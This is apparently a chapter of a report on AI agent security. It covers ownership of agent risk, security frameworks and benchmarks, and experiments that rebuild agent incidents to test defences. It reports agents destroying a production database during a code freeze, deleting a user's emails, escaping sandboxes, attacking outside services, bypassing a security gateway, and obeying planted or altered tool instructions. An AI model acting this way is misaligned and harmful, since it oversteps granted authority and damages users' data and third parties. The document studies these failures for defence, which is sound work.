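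Schellman warns of a single point of failure when the executive who approves a tool also answers for its failures. This is compatible with CoSAI's advice, because CoSAI recommends one owner for each component rather than one for the whole system.

Some companies are responding with a specialist team. In a Microsoft survey, 45% of respondents had a dedicated team for AI security and 35% planned one. More than six in ten said the team would report to a security decision-maker. Such a team could take charge of the limits that nobody set in the refund example. But without control over product design or credentials, it could become another group that assumes somebody else is responsible.

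### What IBM's developers put first

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the people building agents think about this. The researchers interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all with experience of addressing risks in agents that people use directly. Each developer ranked five risks drawn at random from those they considered relevant. Each then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the controls they used.

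| Risk | Developers who raised it, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal data or intellectual property | 14 |
| Attacks on connected tools and data, or damage to them | 10 |
| Breaking the rules set for the agent | 8 |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for an agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
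| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

These developers thought about the agent's behaviour mostly as a question of quality. Only three raised the danger of an outsider gaining access to the agent. The counts include only what came up in conversation, so the others may still have worried about intruders or relied on a security team to deal with them.

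When the developers explained their rankings, they mostly talked about whether the product would succeed. Fourteen considered how a risk would affect the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 how badly it could fail in live use, 11 whether it would break regulations and nine whether it mattered to clients or current business goals. One developer ranked the risk of exploiting users' trust low because it was "much longer along the road map".

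Ranking risks by their effect on a product's success often favours security, because customers leave a product that loses their data. It works less well when outsiders are harmed, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Lee and colleagues found that the developers they studied gave less attention to wider effects such as job losses and users' privacy.

Some developers gave a risk higher priority because nobody fully understood how to reduce it, and lower priority when the fix looked simple. This suggests that teams don't simply choose easy problems. But developers can rank a problem first in an interview without acting on it, and many of the same developers described postponing the work.

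The most common obstacle was engineering cost, which 22 developers mentioned. Fifteen said they had limited ownership of risks that came from another team's components or seemed to fall outside their role. One said that the organisation was responsible once the developer had made the agent as reproducible as possible, and that regulation was "not really my concern". Another developer's agent depended on a vulnerable tool. The team that owned the tool did not prioritise the flaw, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

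The developers also disagreed about users' responsibility. One described an agent as "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if the agent performed badly. Another didn't want a company to fire an employee for an agent's mistake.

Developers often could not tell whether their controls worked. Ten had trouble assessing risks because they lacked reliable correct answers to check against, examples from their own field or tests that resembled live conditions. A developer of a legal and compliance agent said there was "almost no way" to establish whether an answer was correct. Thirteen said mature controls did not yet exist. Seventeen worried that controls gave inconsistent results, often because the controls also used language models. A second model that checks the first, for example, can also make mistakes. If a team can't measure the benefit of such a check, it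 can't show that a week spent on it would prevent more loss than a week spent narrowing the agent's credentials.

The interviews come from one company, IBM, and rely on what people said about their own work. All the developers had already addressed risks in agents, so they were probably more aware of those risks than most developers. The three people who coded the interviews also worked at IBM at the time, although they discussed the themes with researchers from outside the company.

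### Does unclear ownership cause misallocation?

The survey evidence shows a correlation, and a different explanation fits it well. A company that has just started using AI may not yet have a settled owner or dedicated controls. Zeltser reads the result similarly, as a sign that many of these organisations have not made a deliberate decision about securing AI.

Many programmes seem to be at an early stage. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* (2026) reports that 66% of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy but 71% had not tested their AI systems at all. Deloitte found that only 21% of organisations reported mature governance of agents. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers had AI that could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. It can even be unclear whether a programme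 exists, since only 36% of practitioners in the SANS survey reported a formal one, compared with half of leaders.

Even if unclear ownership caused Zeltser's result, the result would not show that effort is misallocated between infrastructure and the model. Having no dedicated control for any AI asset suggests too little effort overall, and the result doesn't show whether unclear ownership draws work towards infrastructure or towards the model.

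The IBM interviews weaken the claim that unclear ownership is only a sign of immaturity. IBM already had an internal AI ethics board and company-wide tools for governing AI, yet 15 of the 35 developers described limited ownership. However, the board and tools may not have covered agents well, and nine developers said agents were too new for established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities to exist.

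The interviews also suggest two ways team boundaries could misdirect effort. The developer whose team worked around another team's vulnerability was spending time on the effects of a flaw that somebody else could have fixed at its source. Developers also typically wrote an agent's rules, including those about users' permissions, into its prompt, and then worried that the agent would break them. A product team controls its prompt but may need another team's help to change an account's rights. If that is why the rules end up in prompts, the boundary leads companies to treat a permissions problem as a problem of model behaviour. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, and nine of the developers had set real limits on data or tools.

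A proper test would follow similar companies before and after some of them named an owner for each agent's permissions. If structure matters, the companies that named owners should shift effort to controls that prevent more loss, while the others should not. Ownership is unlikely to be the only obstacle, because more of IBM's developers mentioned engineering cost, and 12 said that safeguards could make an agent less useful. The retailer could put one person in charge of the refund cap and still postpone building it for either reason.

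## Do security frameworks favour what is easy to measure?

Security frameworks are published sets of controls and practices that companies follow and that auditors or customers ask about. They could pull effort towards infrastructure even where everyone's responsibilities are clear. The argument rests on three premises:

- Auditors and boards reward controls whose presence they can check.
- Infrastructure controls give counts and pass marks, while a model's decisions give probabilities that vary by task.
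- Companies put their effort where the reward is.

There is reasonable evidence that auditors favour controls they can check and that a model's decisions are hard to measure, but much less evidence that companies divide their security effort accordingly. Traditional control catalogues are strongest on infrastructure, while several AI frameworks barely cover it.

### What auditors reward

Business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The supplier describes its own controls, and an accountant tests them against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If the supplier requires a second person to approve every change to a live system, the accountant can check a sample of changes for approvals. A supplier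 could also list a control on what its agent decides, but it would have to define what counts as a pass.

Passing an audit doesn't guarantee security. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three US standards for tax data, card payments and the electric grid, and found 148 security problems that could remain in an organisation that complied fully. Expert partners assessed 49 of these and confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations. Compliance experts told the researchers that organisations commonly use standards as literal checklists.

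This supports the premise for auditors, although none of the three standards was about AI. The study did not cover boards, so the claim that boards reward the same things is based more on plausibility than on data.

### Pass marks and probabilities

A tester can check whether an agent's database account can delete records by logging in with the account and trying. If the database blocks the deletion, it will keep doing so until somebody changes the settings. Checking whether the model will try to delete records means running the task many times, and some doubt remains even if it never tries in any of those runs.

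Wang and colleagues calculate how high a model's true rate of harm could be after it causes no harm in *n* sessions. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96, which gives about 20% after 15 sessions and 11% after 30. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 60 sessions of a reconstructed incident in which an agent had overpaid from a cryptocurrency wallet, so by the same formula its true rate in that set-up could be as high as 6%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 380 sessions without harm, and lowering it to 0.1% would take more than 3,800.

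Knowing whether a test result applies elsewhere is a bigger obstacle than the cost of testing. Wang and colleagues could run a model through all their rebuilt incidents for $0.54 to $47. Differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five main models explained only 2%. A deployer therefore can't rely on the developer's test scores, because the deployer's own databases, tools and tasks matter far more. The 2% might be higher across a wider range of models, since older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of the five did.

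*Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), which assigns responsibility for flaws in agents' tool connections, rates confidence in each fix in broad categories instead of numbers. Numerical ratings would have required structured attack tests and "the difficult task of establishing control benchmarks with a probabilistic system".

A model's score also depends on which test a company chooses. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. AgentHarm contains harmful requests from users, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether pressure to meet a target leads an agent to break rules. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a less safe model.

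| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and found a value of 0.10. This probably understates the agreement, because ten of the eleven models in the calculation scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranks them.

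The AgentDojo scores are also suspicious, because three strong models fell for every attack in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues think the AgentDojo result is genuine, partly because models ranked similarly across its workplaces. But the rankings would be just as similar if the scores had been recorded the wrong way round. Reversing the scores would also make the strongest correlation between two benchmarks (−0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench) positive.

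Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on harmful requests, but Gemini broke rules under pressure almost four times as often as Claude. An auditor who saw only the harmful-request results would conclude that the two models were equally safe.

Infrastructure security can also be hard to measure, so the contrast with model behaviour is less sharp than the question implies. IBM's testers found basic isolation problems in products that had gone through formal reviews, and agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes even though the sandboxes had no direct internet access. Passing a container check shows that the settings are right, but a company also needs to know whether the container will hold the agent.

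### Does effort follow the reward?

Companies are neglecting security controls that would be easy to check. Most organisations in EMA's survey did not give agents least-privilege access, and most in VentureBeat's did not isolate their high-risk agents. An auditor can inspect the rights of an agent's account as easily as the settings of its container, so difficulty of measurement does not explain these gaps. The cost of the work and the fear of disrupting a useful tool are likely reasons.

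The interviews with IBM's developers don't fit the premise well either, because regulation was only one of several influences on how the developers ranked risks, and it wasn't the most common one.

However, *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that organisations that invested in security before a failure later had fewer failures, but that outside pressure reduced this benefit. This may be because organisations under pressure buy whatever satisfies the regulator, or because regulators put more pressure on organisations that already had poor security.

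Even if infrastructure does get more attention, audits may not be the reason. If Zeltser is right that companies extended the tools they already had, the same pattern would appear in unaudited companies. A better test would track companies' work on agents before and after their first audit and compare it with that of similar companies that had no audit.

### What the main frameworks contain

Six frameworks often come up in discussions of agent security. They differ in whether anyone checks compliance and whether they apply to accidental deletions.

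| Framework | What it contains | Who checks it, and how | Does it apply to a deletion with no attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | A large catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as access limits, backups and logging | Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test systems | Yes, through controls on access, changes and backups |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary practices under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | The organisation chooses its own measures | Yes, as a risk to manage, but with no specific technical control |
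| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems | Security teams use it to plan defences and tests | No, because every technique needs an adversary |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ten ranked risks, with suggested controls | Nobody certifies compliance, but a customer or consultant can test against it | Yes, under several entries |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including policies and risk assessments | A certification body audits the management process, not the safety of a particular model | Only if the organisation's own risk assessment includes it |
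| SOC 2 | Criteria for security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and reliable processing | An accountant tests the controls that the company describes | Only if the company's own controls address it |

ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 let companies choose many of their own controls. A company can add a control against accidental deletion, but one that never considers that risk could pass either audit without it. Any bias towards what is easy to measure comes as much from what companies decide to write down as from the frameworks.

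NIST, the US standards agency, is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls made by tailoring the catalogue's standard baselines. NIST plans separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. In August 2026 it still called both "proposed use cases", so assessors had no finished agent overlay to work from. Its project page offered an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The overlays will focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability. This focus wouldn't exclude accidental deletion, which damages integrity and availability.

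### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

The broadest comparison of frameworks dates from March 2026. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 frameworks in a response to a NIST request for information. They worked in four steps:

1. They wrote a technical description of systems in which several agents work together. It runs to 86 chapters.
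2. They prompted a generative AI model to look for threats in each part of the description, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an Nvidia certification in agents reviewed the results.
3. They organised the threats into 193 items in nine categories.
4. They scored each framework on each item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate and indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation.

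A framework's coverage is the share of the 193 items on which it scored at least 2. The table gives some of the results. Nguyen and colleagues publish the share of specific mitigations for OWASP and ATLAS, and the other shares in that column are calculated from their counts.

| Framework | Coverage | Specific mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent-security documents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
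| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model with matching defences | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% | about 5% |
| US Government Accountability Office framework | 40.9% | 0% |
| US Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | 6.2% | 0% |

OWASP's score is for a suite of five documents, including the Top 10, which together have a specific mitigation for only 28 of the 193 items. Most of what counts as coverage is indirect, so the rankings depend heavily on where a scorer draws the line between "minimal" and "moderate". Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often two scorers would agree.

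The list of threats makes low scores likely. The AI model that generated it was prompted to avoid risks already addressed in NIST publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework, and Nguyen and colleagues then scored that framework against the list. Each item also counts equally, however likely or damaging it is. The list has seven items on injection and 34 on non-determinism (an agent behaving differently from one run to the next).

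One of the main conclusions also conflicts with the published scores. According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category, but OWASP's average for identity threats is 2.16. If only half of the items in that category had scored 2 or more, the average could have been at most 2, with that half scoring 3 and the rest scoring 1. OWASP must therefore have covered more than half.

Despite these weaknesses, the scores partly support the measurability argument. Non-determinism is the hardest category to set a pass mark for, and it has the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, 1.23. The Defense Department's guide to AI cybersecurity risk, which builds on a traditional control catalogue, is strongest on infrastructure. Its only top score is for attacks on microservices and Kubernetes, software that runs and coordinates containers. It has no applicable control for instructions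 hidden in web pages.

Some guidance, however, covers model behaviour more fully than infrastructure. NIST's profile for generative AI calls for adversarial testing of models but omits container hardening. The gaps in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are mostly in hardware and distributed infrastructure. The Defense Department's generative AI toolkit requires teams to attack their own systems and watch for changes in behaviour. A company that followed only these documents might do too little infrastructure work.

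### Tracing one deletion through two frameworks

The deletion of SaaStr's live database during a code freeze, with no attacker involved, shows what an auditor might examine in practice. An assessor using SP 800-53 could test at least four controls:

- **Least privilege (AC-6)** applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which would include an agent. The assessor would compare the account's rights with the agent's task. The account might well pass, because development and the live site used the same database and the agent needed to change development data.
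- **Separate test environments (CM-4(1))** would expose the shared database. However, NIST includes this control only in its baseline for high-impact systems, so many organisations could comply without it.
- **Access restrictions for change (CM-5)** requires the organisation to enforce limits on changes to a system. A freeze that existed only in the agent's instructions should fail, provided the assessor thinks to treat the agent as something that makes changes.
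- **Backup (CP-9)** requires copies of the data, and the assessor can ask for a trial restore.

None of these controls tests whether the model would obey the freeze. This supports the claim that traditional frameworks neglect behaviour, but an ordinary control could still have prevented the loss if the organisation had selected it. Separating the databases was enough to protect the live records in Wang and colleagues' rebuild.

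OWASP's list leads to a different assessment. Kumar and colleagues matched the records in their incident registry to the list's ten entries and published the minimum evidence required for each. "Agent Goal Hijack" doesn't fit the SaaStr case because it requires content from an attacker. "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" fits well because it covers using a legitimate tool unsafely within granted privileges. "Rogue Agents" also fits, and OWASP itself put the incident there.

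The choice of OWASP entry affects what an assessor would test. For tool misuse, OWASP recommends a check that runs before each action and limits what each tool may do. The assessor can attempt a deletion and see whether the check blocks it. For a rogue agent, the closest control is monitoring the agent's behaviour. The assessor can confirm that monitoring exists, but will find it much harder to tell whether it would catch the next bad decision in time.

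Such overlaps are common. Of the registry's 451 records within the list's scope, 350 fall under more than one entry. The same problem arises in *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents' tool connections, with tools that change their behaviour after a user approves them. These tools fall under several OWASP entries but match none exactly, which makes the OWASP list less useful to an engineer choosing a fix.

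### What behaviour benchmarks leave out

Ease of measurement also distorts work on model behaviour. To test for prompt injection, a researcher plants an instruction and checks whether the agent carries it out. A test for accidents is harder to design because it needs a realistic hazard and a definition of harm that covers mistakes the researcher might not foresee.

InjecAgent is a good example. It has 1,054 cases, which sounds comprehensive, but the number comes from combining 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks. Kumar and colleagues compared the cases with the twelve kinds of attack surface in their registry and found that they covered three:

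- assistants for office work, with 434 cases
- browser agents, also with 434
- coding agents, with 186.

InjecAgent's test cases do not cover areas such as agents' memory or systems of several agents. Every case depends on an attacker's instruction, so even a perfect score would not show whether an agent is prone to failures that involve no attacker, such as the one at SaaStr. InjecAgent is designed to test injection, so these gaps are not a fault in it, but a company would be wrong to treat the score as a measure of the agent's general safety.

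The wider field has a similar but weaker bias. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and recorded the source of danger in each.

| Source of the danger | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Hostile content in the agent's environment | 13 |
| Interaction with other agents | 9 |
| The task's structure or incentives | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user's harmful request | 4 |

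Wang and colleagues cite this review as evidence that most benchmarks test risks from outside the agent. That is true of 26 of the 40 benchmarks if the nine on interaction between agents are included. But not all of those nine involve an attacker. One of them, MAGPIE, measures how much private information agents reveal while cooperating normally. Without the nine, 17 of the 40 test outside risks, which is less than half.

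The scoring methods are also narrow. Of the 40 benchmarks, 28 use fixed rules to judge whether the agent behaved safely. Such rules are consistent, but they can miss harm that their writers didn't expect. Twenty-four benchmarks measure only safety and not whether the agent did any useful work, so an agent that refused every request would score well. Only two give more weight to more serious harm. In the rest, sending an unnecessary notification could count as much as sending $10,000 to the wrong account.

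None of the 40 benchmarks tests what happens when an agent compresses its stored context and loses a safety instruction, which is how an OpenClaw assistant deleted its user's emails. No one has validated the benchmarks' results against data from real incidents. A company that only worked to raise its scores could become very good at resisting planted text while learning little about accidents, which made up most of the real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

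Accidents can be measured, though. Of the 108 replications in ROGUE-AI, 48 involve no attacker. Each replication rebuilds a reported incident, and nearly all have a matching version without the hazard. Code checks the files, records or payments at the end of the session, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account. Each replication cost an average of $3.28 to build. The method still depends on simulations, and Wang and colleagues tried only ten of the replications in commercial products. The low cost suggests that such tests are scarce more because of researchers' habits than because of any basic limit on measurement.

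### The case for controls that can be checked

In the frameworks' defence, newer ones give agents' decisions and access a prominent place. The first three entries in OWASP's Top 10 are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges. NIST is also publishing a series on agents' identity and authorisation, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

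US agencies have gone further and defined harmful agent behaviour as a type of security incident even when there is no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers "SI control incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the agencies' current term for AI. In these incidents, an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls without being directed to by the operator or an adversary. The ten voluntary practices include watching for unexpected activity, checking that the monitoring works, and verifying containment before restarting the agents. The document links them to controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a company can handle an agent's bad decisions through its existing security programme. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may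 also apply to companies that deploy them.

Official guidance still covers both infrastructure and attackers. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the government's most detailed advice so far on securing the sandboxes where developers test models. The draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released for comment in November focuses on attacks against agents and ways to mitigate them, so a company that used it as a complete list of dangers would overlook accidents.

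A preference for checkable controls may simply be sensible, because a company that can't tell whether a control works may be paying for no protection. Many of IBM's developers had this worry about safeguards that themselves relied on language models. Google's guidance on agents, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, combines both kinds of control. Because the model's own choices are hard to predict, fixed rules outside it examine each requested action. Trained defences and other models add a second, less predictable layer.

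Wang and colleagues' finding about variation supports this reply. If harm depends much more on the environment and the task than on which current model a company uses, then the environment is a reasonable place to start making changes, and those changes are usually easy to verify. On this view, the measurability argument is right that auditors prefer what is easy to measure, but wrong that this preference is a mistake.

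The reply holds only if the check tests what the agent can actually do. An auditor who reads in a policy that an agent has restricted access learns much less than one who signs in with the agent's credentials and tries to delete a table. An agent can also do harm with access it needs. For example, an agent that answers customers must be able to send messages, and no permission setting can ensure that every message is correct. For that risk, a company has to work with probabilities, so an auditor can never record a clean pass.

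## Which controls reduce harm from agents' decisions?

In controlled tests, limits outside the model have reduced harm more reliably than instructions to the model. Most of these limits are permission controls, such as narrow credentials, spending caps and approvals, so the results support work on access control more than work on containers. However, newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, and the approval step that did best in the tests relied on a simulated user who never got tired or careless.

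### Rebuilding incidents with and without the suspected cause

An incident report describes one event, and a model might act differently the next time. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each report by rebuilding the incident offline, along with a matched control that lacks only the hazard identified in the report as the cause. In the SaaStr rebuild, for example, the two versions differ only in which database the tests use. For a prompt injection, the control replaces the planted text with harmless text of the same length.

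The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

*τ* = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

For example, hazards raised GPT-5.6-luna's rate of harm from about 0.2% of sessions (1 of 549) to about 18% (64 of 357).

Code determines whether harm occurred. Each rebuild must pass checks before testing begins. A scripted program that acts recklessly must cause harm in the first version and none in the control. A model from a different developer also checks that an agent would encounter the hazard while doing the task normally, and that the rebuild adds no rule or pressure that wasn't in the report.

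The average results are more dependable than the result for any single incident. Another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions with the rebuilt versions and 11 of 33 with the originals, but the two sets agreed on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents.

### How often the harm recurred

The 108 rebuilds covered 96 incidents, and each of five models ran at least three times in every version of each rebuild. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. The table gives the rates with the hazard present. A rebuild with two causes counts in the row for each cause.

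| Rebuilt incidents | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| No attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
| Any attacker | 60 | 13% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| Prompt injection | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Malicious or altered component | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |
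| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |

These rates don't show how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because every session contained a hazard from a reported incident. Wang and colleagues also chose the incidents to cover many combinations of setting and cause, regardless of how common each combination was.

All five models did more harm in incidents with no attacker than in prompt injections. The gap was large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only one percentage point for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across all types of attack, however, three of the five models did slightly or clearly more harm in incidents with an attacker than in those without one, because malicious components did so much damage.

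Those components succeed because the agent does what the user asked. A user tells the agent to install an extension, and the agent follows its author's setup steps. GPT-5.6-luna ran one malicious installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. Some of these rebuilds are weak tests of the model, though. In two, a mail server secretly copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilds. That figure includes 39 rebuilds in which none of the five models caused harm in the main runs, so it doesn't show that today's agents still make almost all of the reported mistakes. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of the 39, and the other 16 needed a change to the rebuild, such as allowing more turns or adding a missing product detail.

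The five models mostly failed on the same incidents. All five caused harm in 18 of the rebuilt incidents, and none did in 51. The type of cause explained only 18% of the variation in harm, compared with 75% for the particular incident and 2% for the model. Two incidents labelled "wrong target" can therefore have very different results, so a company can't tell from the label alone which control it needs.

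### Why the agents took the harmful step

Agents often saw evidence of danger but did not treat it as dangerous. Wang and colleagues used a model to judge 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the hazard was visible in output the agent had already read. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its own text.

The researchers took the rebuilds that each model had failed most often and changed one element at a time to find out what would have helped.

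| Change | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note stating the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned | 67% to 100% |
| A safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

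The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full warning, where harm occurred in 1 of 40 sessions. In the SaaStr rebuild, the warning was that the tests would drop the production database. The neutral note was the same length, so the improvement came from the warning's content, not the interruption.

In a second experiment, the model in each of 208 sessions chose again at its first harmful step, after a single edit. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. But better information would not help every model. The agent went ahead despite a visible warning in 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions and 15 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 49.

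Warnings also have a practical weakness, because somebody has to know about a hazard to warn about it. A developer who knows that the tests wipe the production database would do better to give the tests a separate database than to write a warning. Warnings are more useful when the hazard can't be removed, as with a command that legitimately deletes old records.

### How well the defences worked

In 62 of the rebuilds, Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. The table adds up their counts for the five models.

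| Defence | How it works | Sessions with harm | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | Adds a rule to the prompt, marks untrusted text or has a model monitor actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 0% to 28% |
| Tool-layer checks | Permits only listed actions, narrows credentials or caps spending | 26 of 730 (4%) | 2% to 5% |
| Confirmation | Asks a simulated user before the agent acts | 0 of 135 | 0% |
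| Data-flow tracking | Records where data came from and restricts where it may go | 0 of 141 | 0% |

The effect of instructions depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm when given instructions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which follow planted text more readily, still caused harm in about a quarter of sessions. Results from tool-layer checks varied much less between models because these checks don't depend on the model following instructions.

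The percentages can't be used to rank the defences precisely, because each defence was tested on different incidents, some of which might have caused no harm even without it. Attacks adapted to the defences brought back some of the prevented harm, mostly against tool-layer checks that looked at the form of an action, and less against data-flow tracking. Confirmation's perfect score is the least tested result because confirmation faced no adapted attacks.

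After a user approves a tool, its description can change to include harmful instructions. The changed tool caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the system compared a fingerprint of the description with the approved version at every call. The fingerprint covers only the description, so a tool whose code changed while its description stayed the same would still pass.

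#### The cost in finished tasks

A control is less useful than it looks if it prevents harm by stopping the agent from doing its work. GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task in 40% of sessions with no defence, 26% with confirmation, 48% with tool-layer checks and 67% with data-flow tracking. Completion probably fell with confirmation because the agent either stopped to wait for an answer or needed a step that the simulated user refused.

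The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than with no defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, finished 78% with it and 66% without. Asking for approval is unlikely to make an agent more capable, so the difference probably reflects which incidents had the defence. Still, the figures suggest that confirmation need not greatly reduce task completion, and that a company should measure the effect with its own model and tasks.

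### The case for limits outside the model

Systems security researchers argue that an agent's designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits where the model can't change them. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out for computer systems in 1975. These include least privilege and complete mediation, which means checking every access to a resource instead of only the first. Tying approval to a tool's name breaks complete mediation, because the system checks the tool once and then keeps trusting it even if it changes.

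Zhang and colleagues illustrate the approach with an AI agent that books travel. A compromised flight-search tool returns a note instructing the agent to pay an attacker $500. In their design, a temporary agent handles the booking with only the data it needs, and a firewall with fixed rules checks each message to and from outside services. The note may still mislead the agent, but the agent has less data to leak and fewer ways to carry out the instruction.

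*Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar advice from security staff at Amazon's cloud business and SANS, who write that "the model is never the control". If an employee may see only some customer records, the database should return only those records to an agent working for that employee. Telling the agent in its prompt to keep the other records secret is weaker, because the agent already has them. The staff also advise against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. Amazon sells tools for controls like these, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its products.

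A limit set outside the model also works when nobody knows why the model made a bad choice. If an agent's account can't delete records, the agent can't delete them, whether it followed planted text, misread a file or misunderstood its task. A filter for hostile text helps only with the first of these causes.

Kodathala looked at how often such limits would apply, using cases from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, chat, files and a command line. Kodathala classed seven of the eleven cases as failures of identity or authorisation at their core, in which an agent acted on a request from someone with no right to make it, or on text that merely claimed authority. Two more cases involved exhausting computing resources, and authorisation could not address the other two.

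Kodathala's gateway runs on a separate machine, verifies who sent each message and checks each tool call against rules that the agent can't read or edit. The 14 models that completed all eight attack scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks on their own. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any of them, partly because the rules denied the tools that the attacks needed. A comparison on nine other cases is more informative, because rules about actions alone blocked four, while rules combined with verified identity blocked all nine. The remaining five attacks used tools that the owner legitimately needed, so blocking them required checking who had sent the request.

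This evidence is thin. Kodathala classified the cases alone and was testing his own product design. Eleven cases from researchers who were trying to cause trouble can't show what share of ordinary harm comes from authorisation failures. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient in a banking test, and agents bypassed it when their built-in tools were still on.

Still, most of the fixes in both studies, including narrow credentials, spending caps, confirmation and verified identity, limit what an agent may do with valid access. Patching the container would have imposed none of these limits. In the SaaStr rebuild, the agent destroyed the production records from inside a container with no outside connection, without needing to escape. The remedy for a bad decision is therefore often outside the model, but in permission design rather than infrastructure hardening.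 The main exception is malicious components, which had the highest rates of harm of any cause. The defences against them, pinning versions and vetting packages, are infrastructure work.

### How much better models have become

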